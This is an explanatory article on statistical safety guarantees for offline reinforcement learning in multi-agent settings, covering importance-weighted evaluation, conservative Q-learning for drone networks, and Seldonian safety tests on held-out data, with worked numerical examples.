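# Statistical guarantees for policies learned offline in safety-critical multi-agent settings

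## What an offline policy is and what a statistical guarantee about it says

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy, or a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of recorded interactions, without running new trials. It suits settings where trials are expensive or dangerous. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) describes one such setting, a warehouse where several robots carry packages from the shelves to a loading area. The operator can change the software of only one robot, because the others run proprietary programs. Some of the others slow down to avoid crashes, and some drive fast to keep up their throughput. If the warehouse has kept records of past shifts, an algorithm can use them to learn a better policy for the one robot.

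Before the robot drives that way among the others, the operator will want to know how often it will hit something. But as Zorzi and colleagues point out, most offline algorithms return a policy without any statistical guarantee about undesirable behaviour. Such a guarantee is a statement about how the policy will behave, together with a limit on the chance that the statement is false.

### Policies and recorded runs

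The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the system moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. For the warehouse, a state might list the positions and loads of all the robots, and the actions might be to go, to wait or to turn. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. One recorded run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

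return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy's expected return is the average return over all the trajectories it could produce. Costs are summed and averaged in the same way as rewards but measure harm, for instance 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise.

The behaviour policy is the policy, or set of policies, that produced the recorded data. A candidate policy is a new one under consideration for deployment. Because the candidate acts differently, it brings about situations that the data hardly contain, a problem called distribution shift. If the old software nearly always stopped at crossings, the log has few runs in which the robot drove straight through with another machine close by, and a policy that drives straight through relies on guesses about what happens next. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an action from outside the dataset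 can lead to a state where the value estimates are unreliable. The errors compound from there, and the algorithm cannot correct them by trying again. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means valuing poorly recorded actions at or near the lowest value the data allow. This makes a policy more careful but does not measure how safe it is.

### Several agents in one space

When more than one agent acts, the next state depends on the joint action, the combination of what all of them do at that step. The multi-agent form of the decision process is the Markov game. In it each agent i has its own policy πᵢ and its own expected return Jᵢ, which depends on everybody's policies. A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest return it can get while the others keep theirs. If every agent is already playing a best response, the policies form a Nash equilibrium: no agent gains from a unilateral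 deviation, a change of its own policy alone. The equilibrium gap measures how far a set of policies is from that point. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) defines it as a sum over the agents:

gap = Σᵢ (return of agent i's best response − its present return)

The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive elsewhere. It measures the agents' incentives to deviate and does not directly measure harm. If each robot's reward weights delivery time heavily and collisions lightly, two robots can be at an equilibrium and still collide every day.

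The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has five possible actions per step, three robots have 125 joint actions and ten have almost ten million. A dataset of a given size therefore covers an exponentially smaller fraction of the joint actions as agents are added, even if it represents each agent's own actions well (Jin and Montana, 2026, *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL*). For example, the log may show robot A entering the crossing a thousand times and robot B entering it a thousand times, but never both at once. This makes data coverage, the extent to which the dataset contains the states and joint actions that a given policy would produce, much harder to obtain with several agents. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) showed that learning an equilibrium also requires coverage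 of unilateral deviations.

Distribution shift is milder when most of the agents keep behaving as they did in the recorded data. *Partial Action Replacement* (Jin and Montana, 2025) proves that if the agents acted independently while the data were being collected, the shift grows only linearly with the number of agents that depart from their recorded behaviour. If the old policies were tightly coordinated, changing one agent and leaving the rest as recorded can produce combinations of actions far from any in the log.

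### The four parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee specifies the quantity it bounds, the random process its probability refers to, the size of that probability, and the assumptions it requires.

Safety guarantees can bound different quantities. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations. A popular one limits the expected cumulative cost, which is an average over runs. Others limit the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state, require the total cost of a run to stay under a threshold with probability 1, or impose a limit at every step. In games, a guarantee can also bound what an agent could gain by deviating from its policy.

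Suppose one warehouse policy has a single collision in one run out of 100, and another has ten collisions in one run out of 1,000. Both average 0.01 collisions per run, so both meet or both exceed any limit on the average, but a run is ten times as likely to include a collision under the first policy. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that limiting expected cumulative cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a collision during an episode.

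The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues also give. So if runs average 0.01 collisions, at most 1% of them have a collision. Discounting weakens this bound. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts only 0.13 as much as one at the start, so for runs of that length one has to multiply a limit on the expected discounted count by about 7.5 to get a limit on the probability.

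Next comes the source of the randomness, where misreadings are easiest. Chance enters twice. Runs of the same policy turn out differently, and the averages above already take account of that. The dataset is itself a random draw: had the warehouse recorded other shifts, the algorithm would have seen other data and perhaps returned another policy. The failure probability δ refers to this second kind of chance. Write D for the dataset and π_D for the policy that the algorithm returns from it. A guarantee on the average cost then has the form

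Pr over D (average cost of π_D ≤ c) ≥ 1 − δ

With c = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee means that if the operator repeated the whole procedure on many independent datasets, at most 5% of the repetitions would produce a policy whose average cost is above 0.01. The 5% is not the share of runs that end in a collision. It is also not the probability that the policy now in hand is unsafe, because that policy's average cost is a fixed number that is either above 0.01 or not.

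The same confusion arises with confidence intervals. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misinterpretations, explains that the 95% refers to how often such intervals, computed from very many studies, would contain the true value if every assumption behind them were correct. Misunderstanding this is common even among people with long experience, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies. Loose phrasing in machine learning can lead to the same mistake. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes algorithms that keep the probability of undesirable behaviour at or below δ. This is shorthand for the probability, over datasets, that the algorithm returns a solution that breaks the stated limit, but a reader could easily take it as a rate of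 accidents.

The last part of a guarantee is its assumptions. These typically include that the recorded trajectories are independent, that the behaviour policy's action probabilities are known, that costs have a known maximum, and that the environment, including the other agents, will be the same at deployment as it was during recording. No statistical test on the recorded data can confirm the last assumption.

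Some published guarantees also hold only approximately. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that researchers use normal approximations instead. Radi (2022), in *A Framework for Safe Evaluation of Offline Learning*, relies on bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and acknowledges that the true error rate of such bounds may be larger than δ. With approximate methods like these, a stated δ of 5% is a target for the error rate, not a guaranteed limit.

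### From a sample to a bound

The tools that turn a sample into a guarantee are concentration inequalities. They limit how far the average of a sample is likely to lie from the true average. The best known is Hoeffding's. For n independent observations that all fall within a range of width b, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|sample average − true average| ≤ b √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Suppose the operator runs a policy 10,000 times and scores each run 1 if it has a collision and 0 if not. Then b = 1, and with δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.014. An observed collision rate of 2% therefore puts the true rate between 0.6% and 3.4%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The margin is less sensitive to δ, which enters through a logarithm, so lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% widens the margin by a factor of only about 1.4.

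The inequality holds for a policy that was fixed before anyone looked at the data. An algorithm that searches the data for the highest-scoring policy tends to pick one that scored well partly by chance, so the bound doesn't apply to that policy without a correction. One fix is to learn the policy on one part of the data and test it on the other, as Radi does. If several candidates are tested, dividing δ by their number keeps the total chance of error within δ. With 1,000 candidates, this increases the margin in the example from 0.014 to 0.023.

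Safety-critical work is mostly concerned with rare events, for which a simpler calculation gives a tighter bound. If a policy's collision probability per run is p, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3/n that chance is about 5%, and for any larger p it is smaller. So if no collision occurs in n runs, the collision probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

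To show in this way that the rate is below one in a million, the operator needs about three million runs without a collision. At 1,000 runs a day, that takes a little over eight years, and a single collision invalidates the calculation. With Hoeffding's inequality, even in its one-sided form, the operator would need about 1.5 trillion runs to reach a margin of one in a million, because the inequality does not take into account that outcomes vary little when the rate is close to zero.

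The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, according to the report as quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This distance is 3 divided by the death rate per mile.

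All of these calculations count runs of the very policy in question. The offline learner has none.

### Judging a policy that has never run

Off-policy evaluation is the estimation of how one policy would perform from data that another produced. Its basic tool is the importance weight, the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. For a trajectory of H steps it is a product of H ratios:

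w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / π_b(a_H | s_H)]

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the behaviour policy. The warehouse's state-transition probabilities would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and we can compute the weight without a model of the warehouse. Multiplying the cost of each recorded trajectory by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the new policy's expected cost.

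A robot's old software chose at every crossing to go or wait, each with probability 0.5. The new policy goes with probability 0.66, so a recorded "go" has weight 0.66/0.5 = 1.32 and a recorded "wait" has weight 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. A run with two goes and one wait has weight 1.32 × 1.32 × 0.68, or about 1.18. It counts for slightly more than one run because the new policy would produce it slightly more often than the old software would.

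The estimate is right on average if the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action the new policy might take (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). If the old software never went through a particular crossing, no weight can make up for the missing runs.

In a group of agents, the ratio is over joint actions. It reduces to the ratio for the ego agent, the one whose policy we control, if the teammates choose their actions in each state independently of the ego agent's action and follow the same policies at deployment as in the records. Their probabilities are then the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. Zorzi and colleagues derive the result from these two assumptions. A teammate may still react to the new policy, for example by braking when the ego agent comes close, because its own policy already depends on the state.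 But if its manufacturer updates that policy between the recording and the deployment, the teammate's probabilities no longer cancel and the estimate is no longer valid.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, especially when the weights vary widely. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) proves an upper bound on the variance of the estimate that shrinks with the effective sample size rather than the raw number of trajectories. The effective sample size is the number of trajectories divided by the second moment of the weights (the average of their squares). In the coin-toss example, where the change of behaviour is modest, the second moment for one step is half of 1.32² plus half of 0.68², or about 1.1.

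Now suppose each run has 20 steps, and at each step every robot that changes its policy contributes an independent factor with a second moment of 1.1 to the importance weight. The second moments of independent factors multiply. If one robot changes its policy, the weight's second moment is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, so 10,000 recorded trajectories give an effective sample size of about 1,490. If three robots change their policies, the second moment is 1.1⁶⁰, or about 304, and the effective sample size is about 33.

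| Robots that change policy | Second moment of the weight | Effective number of trajectories, out of 10,000 | Bound on the collision probability after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| one | 6.7 | 1,490 | 4.5% |
| two | 45 | 221 | 12% |
| three | 304 | 33 | 30% |

The last column assumes that none of the 10,000 recorded runs had a collision. The zero-failure rule then bounds the collision probability of the old policies at 3/10,000 with 95% confidence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the collision probability of the new policies is at most the square root of the product of that bound and the second moment of the weight. For three changed robots, this comes to 30%. The true probability may be far lower, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the new policies make precisely those runs that end in a collision more likely. The recorded runs alone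 cannot rule that case out. This is consistent with the linear growth that Jin and Montana proved, which concerns how far the distribution moves away from the data. The variance of the weights is a different measure of the same change, and it multiplies from robot to robot.

Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful bound here because it depends on the largest value an observation can take, and a run of 20 goes has weight 1.32²⁰, roughly 260. The margin for 10,000 trajectories rises from 0.014 to about 3.5, while the probability being estimated cannot exceed 1. Jiang and Xie state the general rule that if the ratio at one step can reach C, the weight over H steps can reach Cᴴ, and the data needed grow in the same proportion.

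A system with one state and two actions illustrates the waste. The recorded policy chooses between the actions at random, and the new policy always takes the first. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded run in a million takes the first action at every step, and every other run gets weight zero. A set of 10,000 runs will most likely contain no usable run, although it records each action about 100,000 times in the system's only state.

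*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), which gave this problem its name, proposes weighting single steps instead of whole trajectories, based on how often each policy visits a given state and takes a given action there, so that the weights no longer multiply along the run. This requires estimating those frequencies for a policy that has never run, and any error in the estimates carries over into the result. The data must also cover the states the new policy would visit and the actions it would take there. In a Markov game, the data must cover joint actions, which becomes harder with each additional agent that changes its policy.

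## Drone networks trained with conservative value estimates

Many offline algorithms avoid importance weights. They estimate a value for each action, choose the actions with the highest values, and use pessimism to avoid overestimating those values. *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a small network of drones that collect readings from low-power sensors spread over an area, part of which is dangerous. The pessimism comes from conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The resulting policies do well in simulation, but the method does not bound how often a drone will enter the dangerous part.

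### Why unrecorded actions look too good

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It moves each estimate towards a target computed from a recorded transition, in which action a in state s led to reward r and next state s′:

target = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over every action available in s′, including actions that appear in no recorded run. The values of these actions are whatever the neural network outputs, and taking the maximum favors overestimates. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 10, and the network's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 13 on average. The next update passes the excess to the preceding state, and later updates carry it further back. With γ = 0.99, an excess of 3 at every state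 builds up to about 300.

Offline training has no new trials to correct these estimates. Kumar and colleagues measured the resulting error on recorded data from a simulated one-legged robot. On one dataset, taking the lower of two networks' estimates, a common safeguard, still overstated the policy's value by 26 trillion.

### The conservative penalty

Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the usual loss. In the version that Eldeeb and colleagues use, the loss is

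½ × average of (target − Q(s, a))² + α × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, ã) − Q(s, a) ]

Both averages are over the recorded transitions, and the sum inside the logarithm is over all possible actions ã. The first term is ordinary Q-learning. In the second, the logarithm smoothly approximates the highest value of any action in that state, recorded or not. Subtracting the recorded action's value gives roughly the margin between the highest-valued action and the recorded one. The weight α sets how much this margin counts.

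If two actions have values 5 and 3, the logarithm of their summed exponentials is 5.13. Subtracting the recorded action's value gives a penalty of 0.13 if the data contain the first action and 2.13 if they contain the second. Training reduces this penalty by lowering the values of high-valued actions that were rarely recorded and raising the values of the recorded ones.

For values stored in a table, Kumar and colleagues work out the effect exactly. Each update lowers the value of an action by α(π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) − 1), where π is the new policy and π_b the behaviour policy. An action that the new policy takes nine times as often as the old one loses 8α. An action that it takes less often gains a little. On average over the new policy's own choices, the reduction is α D(s), with

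D(s) = Σ π(a | s)² / π_b(a | s) − 1

D is the second moment of the one-step importance weight, minus 1. For the warehouse robot that goes through crossings with probability 0.66 instead of 0.5, D is about 0.1. The penalty therefore grows as the policy departs from the data, which also makes importance weighting less precise. However, a designer chooses α, whereas the margin of a statistical bound follows from the data and δ.

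### Bad luck and missing data

Eldeeb and colleagues combine the penalty with a method that accounts for randomness in the return. For each action, their network outputs N numbers, θ₁ to θ_N, which estimate quantiles of the return. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the value that the worst tenth of returns fall below. The risk-averse version spreads all N quantiles over the lowest 15% of the distribution, and each drone takes the action with the highest average across its N numbers. That average estimates the conditional value at risk, which is the mean return over the worst 15% of outcomes.

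Suppose a policy returns 10 in 90 of 100 runs and −50 in the other ten. Its mean return is 4, but its conditional value at risk at the 15% level, which is the mean of its worst 15 runs, is −30. A policy that always returns 3 has a lower mean but a much better conditional value at risk of 3.

In the loss, a quantile-regression term replaces the squared error and weighs overestimates and underestimates unequally, so that each output settles at its own quantile. The penalty is unchanged except that it applies to each θⱼ, and the loss averages over j. The quantiles account for randomness in the environment, which would remain even with unlimited data, while the penalty accounts for limited data. Neither gives the probability that the estimates are wrong. The average over the worst 15% is also estimated from the log, and the method provides no margin of error for it.

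The drones can train independently or jointly. In independent training, each drone i learns its own values Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) and treats the other drones as part of the environment. In joint training, the value of a joint action is a sum of one term per drone,

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a₁) + Q₂(s, a₂) + …

and the algorithm fits the sum to the shared reward. Each drone then acts on its own term.

Neither scheme can represent two actions that are safe separately but disastrous together. For example, two drones at a narrow gap each choose once whether to wait or go. The reward is 0 if both wait, 10 if only one goes, and −100 if both go and crash. The log contains equal numbers of cases where both wait, only the first goes, and only the second goes, but no crashes. Without a penalty, joint training values the crash at 20, because it adds 10 for each drone that goes. With α = 1, the penalty weight used in the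 drone study, the estimate is still about 12, and both drones choose to go. Independent training produces the same crash. The penalty barely affects the action of going because the log has many examples of each drone going, though never both at once.

### Results for two and three drones

The simulated drones move over a grid of ten by ten cells, each 100 metres wide, with a risk region of five by four cells in the middle. At every step, each drone moves to a neighbouring cell or hovers, and chooses one sensor to serve or none. The reward falls as the sensors' last readings get older and as the sensors use more transmission power. While any drone is in the risk region, each step has a 0.1 probability of an extra penalty. The region can represent an area where collisions are likely or where obstacles block the signal. The reward has no term for collisions between drones, so the experiment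 tests only how well they avoid a dangerous area.

Eldeeb and colleagues created their dataset by training drones online in the simulator and keeping 6% or 16% of the recorded transitions. In the experiments that trained two drones independently, the methods without a conservative penalty failed to converge, while the conservative quantile methods reached their highest return after about 30 epochs. When the researchers raised the penalty for the risk region and cut the data to 6%, joint training did much better than independent training.

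They then trained three drones jointly on the 6% dataset, with 15 sensors to serve, and tested each finished policy for 100 episodes. The first row of the table shows drones that learned online, for comparison. Returns are in thousands, and higher is better.

| Method | Average return | Average of the worst 15% of episodes | Time steps with a drone in the risk region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning online | −1.56 | −1.96 | 11.83% |
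| Q-learning offline, no penalty | −4.90 | −5.49 | 8.29% |
| Quantiles, no penalty | −4.30 | −4.57 | 6.85% |
| Conservative Q-learning | −3.85 | −4.47 | 17.7% |
| Conservative quantiles, all outcomes | −1.40 | −2.18 | 8.56% |
| Conservative quantiles, worst 15% | −1.36 | −1.85 | 5.83% |

The risk-averse version is best in every column, and its average return exceeds that of the drones that learned online. But drones trained with plain conservative Q-learning spent more than twice as much time in the risk region as those trained with the same method without the penalty. This is probably because the penalty favours recorded behaviour, and the drones that produced the data also flew through the region. A conservative policy in this sense stays close to its data, so its safety depends on what the data contain.

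Even the best policy had a drone in the risk region in 5.83% of time steps. With a 0.1 chance of a penalty in each of those steps, a penalty would occur roughly once every 170 steps. The study gives no confidence interval. If the 100 episodes were equally long, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true share could be as high as 19%. A sharper inequality would narrow the margin, but it would still require test runs, which an operator with only a log doesn't have.

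### Why the lower-bound theorem is not a certificate

Kumar and colleagues do prove a theorem with a failure probability in it. Take a fixed policy and values stored in a table. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated value of the policy in every recorded state is no higher than its true value, provided that

α > C R_max / (1 − γ) × max over s of 1 / ( √n(s) D(s) )

Here n(s) is the number of times state s appears in the dataset, R_max is the largest possible reward, and C is a constant that depends on δ and on how variable the rewards and transitions are. If an operator could confirm that this condition holds, they could treat the estimate as a lower bound on the policy's expected return.

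The constant C depends on properties of the environment that the operator does not know. The operator could use a worst-case value instead, but for the transitions this value grows with the number of possible states. In the drone problem, a state consists of every drone's position and the age of every sensor's last reading, capped at 100 steps. Two drones and ten sensors give up to 10²⁴ combinations, so most states in a log will appear only once.

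Even under generous assumptions, the bound can be useless. Let C = 1, R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, and suppose the dataset contains every state 100 times and D is 0.1 everywhere. The theorem then requires an α of about 100, which lowers the estimated value by about 1,000. No return can be below −100 in this example, so a lower bound of −900 or less provides no information. Reducing the estimate by only 10 would require a dataset that contains every state a million times.

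The threshold also depends on the learned policy. In a state where the learned policy acts the same as the old one, D is zero and no finite α meets the condition. A larger α pulls the learned policy towards the old one, which shrinks D and raises the threshold.

In practice researchers tune α instead of taking its value from the theorem. For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues set it to 0.5, 1 or 4, depending on the experiment. For robot control, they adjusted it automatically to keep the penalty near a budget they chose by hand. Eldeeb and colleagues set it to 1.

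Neural networks violate the proof's other assumptions, which are that the table can hold the result of every update exactly and that the behaviour policy sometimes took every action in every recorded state. Two drones with ten sensors have 3,025 joint actions, and a state that appears once in the log is recorded with only one of them. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear functions and to networks under an idealised model of training, but the required α then also depends on the network's error in approximating the true values. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

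"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also checks the estimates in simulation. On three datasets from the one-legged robot, conservative Q-learning put the policy's value between 7 and 43 below its actual return, while all the other methods compared overstated it. This is good evidence that the penalty works as intended on those datasets, but it gives no probability of error on a new one. Even a lower bound on return would not limit harm under a reward like the drones', where fresher readings can make up for time spent in the risk region. Another theorem in the paper limits how far the new policy's return can fall below the old one's, but that limit depends on the same kind of unknown constants.

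### Benchmarks with a cost limit

Later work measures harm as a cost, separate from reward, and sets a limit on it. Xia and Xu (2025) describe *MOSDT* as the first algorithm for offline safe learning with several agents, and the accompanying MOSDB as the first dataset and benchmark for it. MOSDT is a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the preceding sequence of observations, actions and returns. In training, a teacher network combines information from all the agents, and each agent's student network learns to match it using only what that agent observes. The student also receives a signal that labels the cumulative cost as "safe" or "unsafe". Only the student networks run at deployment, and they are identical copies, which keeps the system small as agents are added.

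MOSDT had the highest return in 14 of the benchmark's 18 simulated tasks, "while ensuring complete safety". For each task, *MOSDT* reports one cumulative cost and compares it with a limit of 25. Such benchmarks conventionally average the cost over test runs in the simulator, so if each unsafe step adds 1, a policy can average 25 unsafe steps per run and still count as "safe". Single runs can have far more. The safety claim has no δ and describes how particular trained policies did in particular simulations. Without the teacher, some of the policies became unsafe.

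Single-agent research gives reason for caution about such sequence models. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aimed to let the user change the cost limit at deployment without retraining. But Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that these models do not reliably stay within the cost limit because they treat it as a target, just like the desired return. Their alternative met the limit in 35 of 38 tasks. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that asking for a high return and a low cost often fails when the dataset has few runs that achieve both. In all this work, researchers run the policies to find out which ones exceed the limit.

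Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Control Barrier Functions-Guided Diffusion Model for Safe Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use barrier functions, a tool from control theory that can provide safety proofs. A barrier function h is non-negative in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. If h keeps at least some fixed positive fraction of its value at every step from a safe state, an agent that starts safe stays safe forever. In this paper, each agent's h is a neural network, and a diffusion model is trained to generate trajectories, with a penalty for violating the condition. A second network then infers the actions that should produce those trajectories. A small penalty shows that the condition nearly holds on the sampled trajectories, but the proof requires it to hold in every safe state under the real dynamics. Guo and colleagues report substantial safety improvements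 in simulation and describe the barrier functions as "safety surrogates".

Stable training is a recent achievement. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) studies networks that mix the agents' values in a nonlinear way instead of adding them up. In a small example game, a safe choice gives a reward of 7 and a risky one can give 8 if the agents coordinate. Adding the values underestimates the risky choice and leads to the reward of 7, while nonlinear mixing leads to 8. But mixing also spreads each agent's errors to the others. If it amplifies them by more than a factor of 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor, the errors grow with each update. In one test, the values grew exponentially even though the data came from experts. Rescaling the values in every batch by their average deviation stopped the growth without changing the solution that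 the updates are meant to reach.

This also matters for the lower-bound theorem, because the theorem describes the values the updates converge to, and diverging updates never reach them. In 16,384 training runs, Lee and colleagues found that performance depends much more on how the agents' values are combined and how the policy is derived from them than on the rule for learning the values. They also found that small departures from the recorded actions, which can help a single agent, can ruin a team's coordination. They did not include explicit pessimism in the comparison, and they ranked the methods by return, not by safety cost.

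### The case for conservative methods

Conservative methods learn usable policies where weighting whole trajectories would leave almost no effective data. They do not need the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and they work with large networks and high-dimensional inputs. Trained on images from 1% of the recorded play of the Atari game Q*bert, conservative Q-learning scored about 14,000 points, while the best earlier method that Kumar and colleagues tested scored 384. The drones learned from 6% of the transitions of an online run.

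Some pessimistic methods also have proven guarantees. In 2024 Honghao Wei and colleagues published Weighted Safe Actor-Critic (WSAC), which learns pessimistic estimates of reward and cost relative to a reference policy. For a single agent, they prove that with high probability the returned policy earns at least as much reward as the reference policy and is at least as safe, up to an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data. The proof assumes that the data cover the reference policy and that the chosen class of functions can represent the true values. Researchers have also proved guarantees for pessimistic algorithms in two-player games, under stricter conditions on data coverage.

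When no such theorem applies, an operator can still train a candidate policy with a conservative method and then test it on data not used in training.

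## An insulin-dosing policy that must pass a safety test

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposes the Seldonian framework, a general way to design learning algorithms that centers on a test on held-out data. One of the paper's examples is an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. This example involves only one agent, but the method that Zorzi and colleagues use for the warehouse robot descends from the framework.

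### What the user specifies

The user of a Seldonian algorithm supplies one or more measures of undesirable behaviour and a failure probability δ for each. A measure is a function g that gives every policy a number, where a number above zero means that the policy is unacceptable. If the algorithm returns the policy π_D from the dataset D, it has to satisfy, for each measure i,

Pr over D ( gᵢ(π_D) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ

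In the diabetes example, g is the prevalence of low blood sugar under the new policy minus its prevalence under the old one. The user does not need to know g for any policy, because the algorithm estimates it. The limit δ applies to each requirement separately, so with two requirements at δ = 5%, there is up to a 10% chance that the returned policy breaks at least one.

The drone study in the previous section penalized danger in the reward, so someone had to choose the size of the penalty. Even a large penalty does not ensure that an algorithm with limited data finds a policy that avoids the danger. In the Seldonian framework, the user directly specifies a limit on the danger, and the algorithm's designer is responsible for meeting it.

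If the data do not support any new policy at the required confidence, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable by definition. Abstaining makes sense if an existing policy can stay in use, as when a patient keeps the doctor's current settings. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not suit problems without such a fallback. They also point out that an algorithm that always abstains would meet every requirement, so a useful one has to abstain as rarely as it safely can.

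### Choosing a candidate and testing it

The usual Seldonian algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the data at random, for example 20% for choosing a policy and 80% for testing it.
2. Use the smaller part to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the larger part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability 1 − δ. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

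The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test in the third step. An unacceptable candidate has a g above zero, so it can pass only if the bound falls below the true value of g, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds however the algorithm chose the candidate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) note in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, which presents an earlier version of the method, that any offline learning algorithm could supply the candidate. Conservative Q-learning is one algorithm that could be used.

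A poor choice of candidate leads to abstention, so the second step tries to predict the result of the test. In the 2019 algorithms, this step computes the bound that the test would give, but doubles the margin if the test uses Student's t, because the best of many policies may look good partly by luck. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* also keeps the candidate close to the old policy by mixing the two. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and the mixture gives both policies equal weight, the new probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7.

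Using all the data both to choose a policy and to test it would give each step more data but void the guarantee. Suppose two unacceptable policies each have a 5% chance of passing a test on the same data. If the algorithm returns whichever one passes, its chance of returning an unacceptable policy can be almost 10%. With 100 such policies and independent results, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time.

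For the same reason, an operator cannot keep adjusting a rejected candidate and retesting it on the same held-out data until it passes. Even with fresh test data in every round, the chances of error add up. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that over k rounds the probability of ever accepting a bad policy is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. Ten rounds at δ = 5% therefore allow an error probability of up to 50%, and an operator who wants to limit it to 5% overall has to run each round at δ = 0.5%.

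### Two ways to compute the bound

Let Z₁ to Zₙ be the harm in n independent held-out runs, each between 0 and 1, with average Z̄ and sample variance s². An empirical Bernstein bound, in the version that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved, states that with probability at least 1 − δ

true average ≤ Z̄ + √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

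This bound holds for any n ≥ 2 and any distribution on that range. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, it gives a narrower margin when the harm varies little from run to run. The last term accounts for estimating the variance from the same sample.

Student's t-test gives

true average ≤ Z̄ + t s / √n

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.65 for large samples and δ = 5%. This bound is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem that is nearly true for large samples, but how large they must be depends on the unknown distribution. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption like this one.

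To compare the bounds, suppose each run is scored 1 if it causes harm and 0 if it doesn't, and exactly 1% of the held-out runs caused harm. The table gives the upper bounds on the true rate of harm at δ = 5%. The last column is the exact binomial bound, which is available only because every outcome is 0 or 1.

| Held-out runs | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Student's t | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
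| 100 | 13.2% | 12.4% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With 100 runs, the empirical Bernstein bound is far too conservative and the Student's t bound is not conservative enough. The t-test does worst when the sample contains no harm. If the true rate of harm is 1%, this happens in 37% of samples of 100 runs. The sample mean and variance are then both zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero. Its error rate is therefore at least 37%, instead of the intended 5%. The empirical Bernstein bound for the same sample is 8.7%, which is loose but correct.

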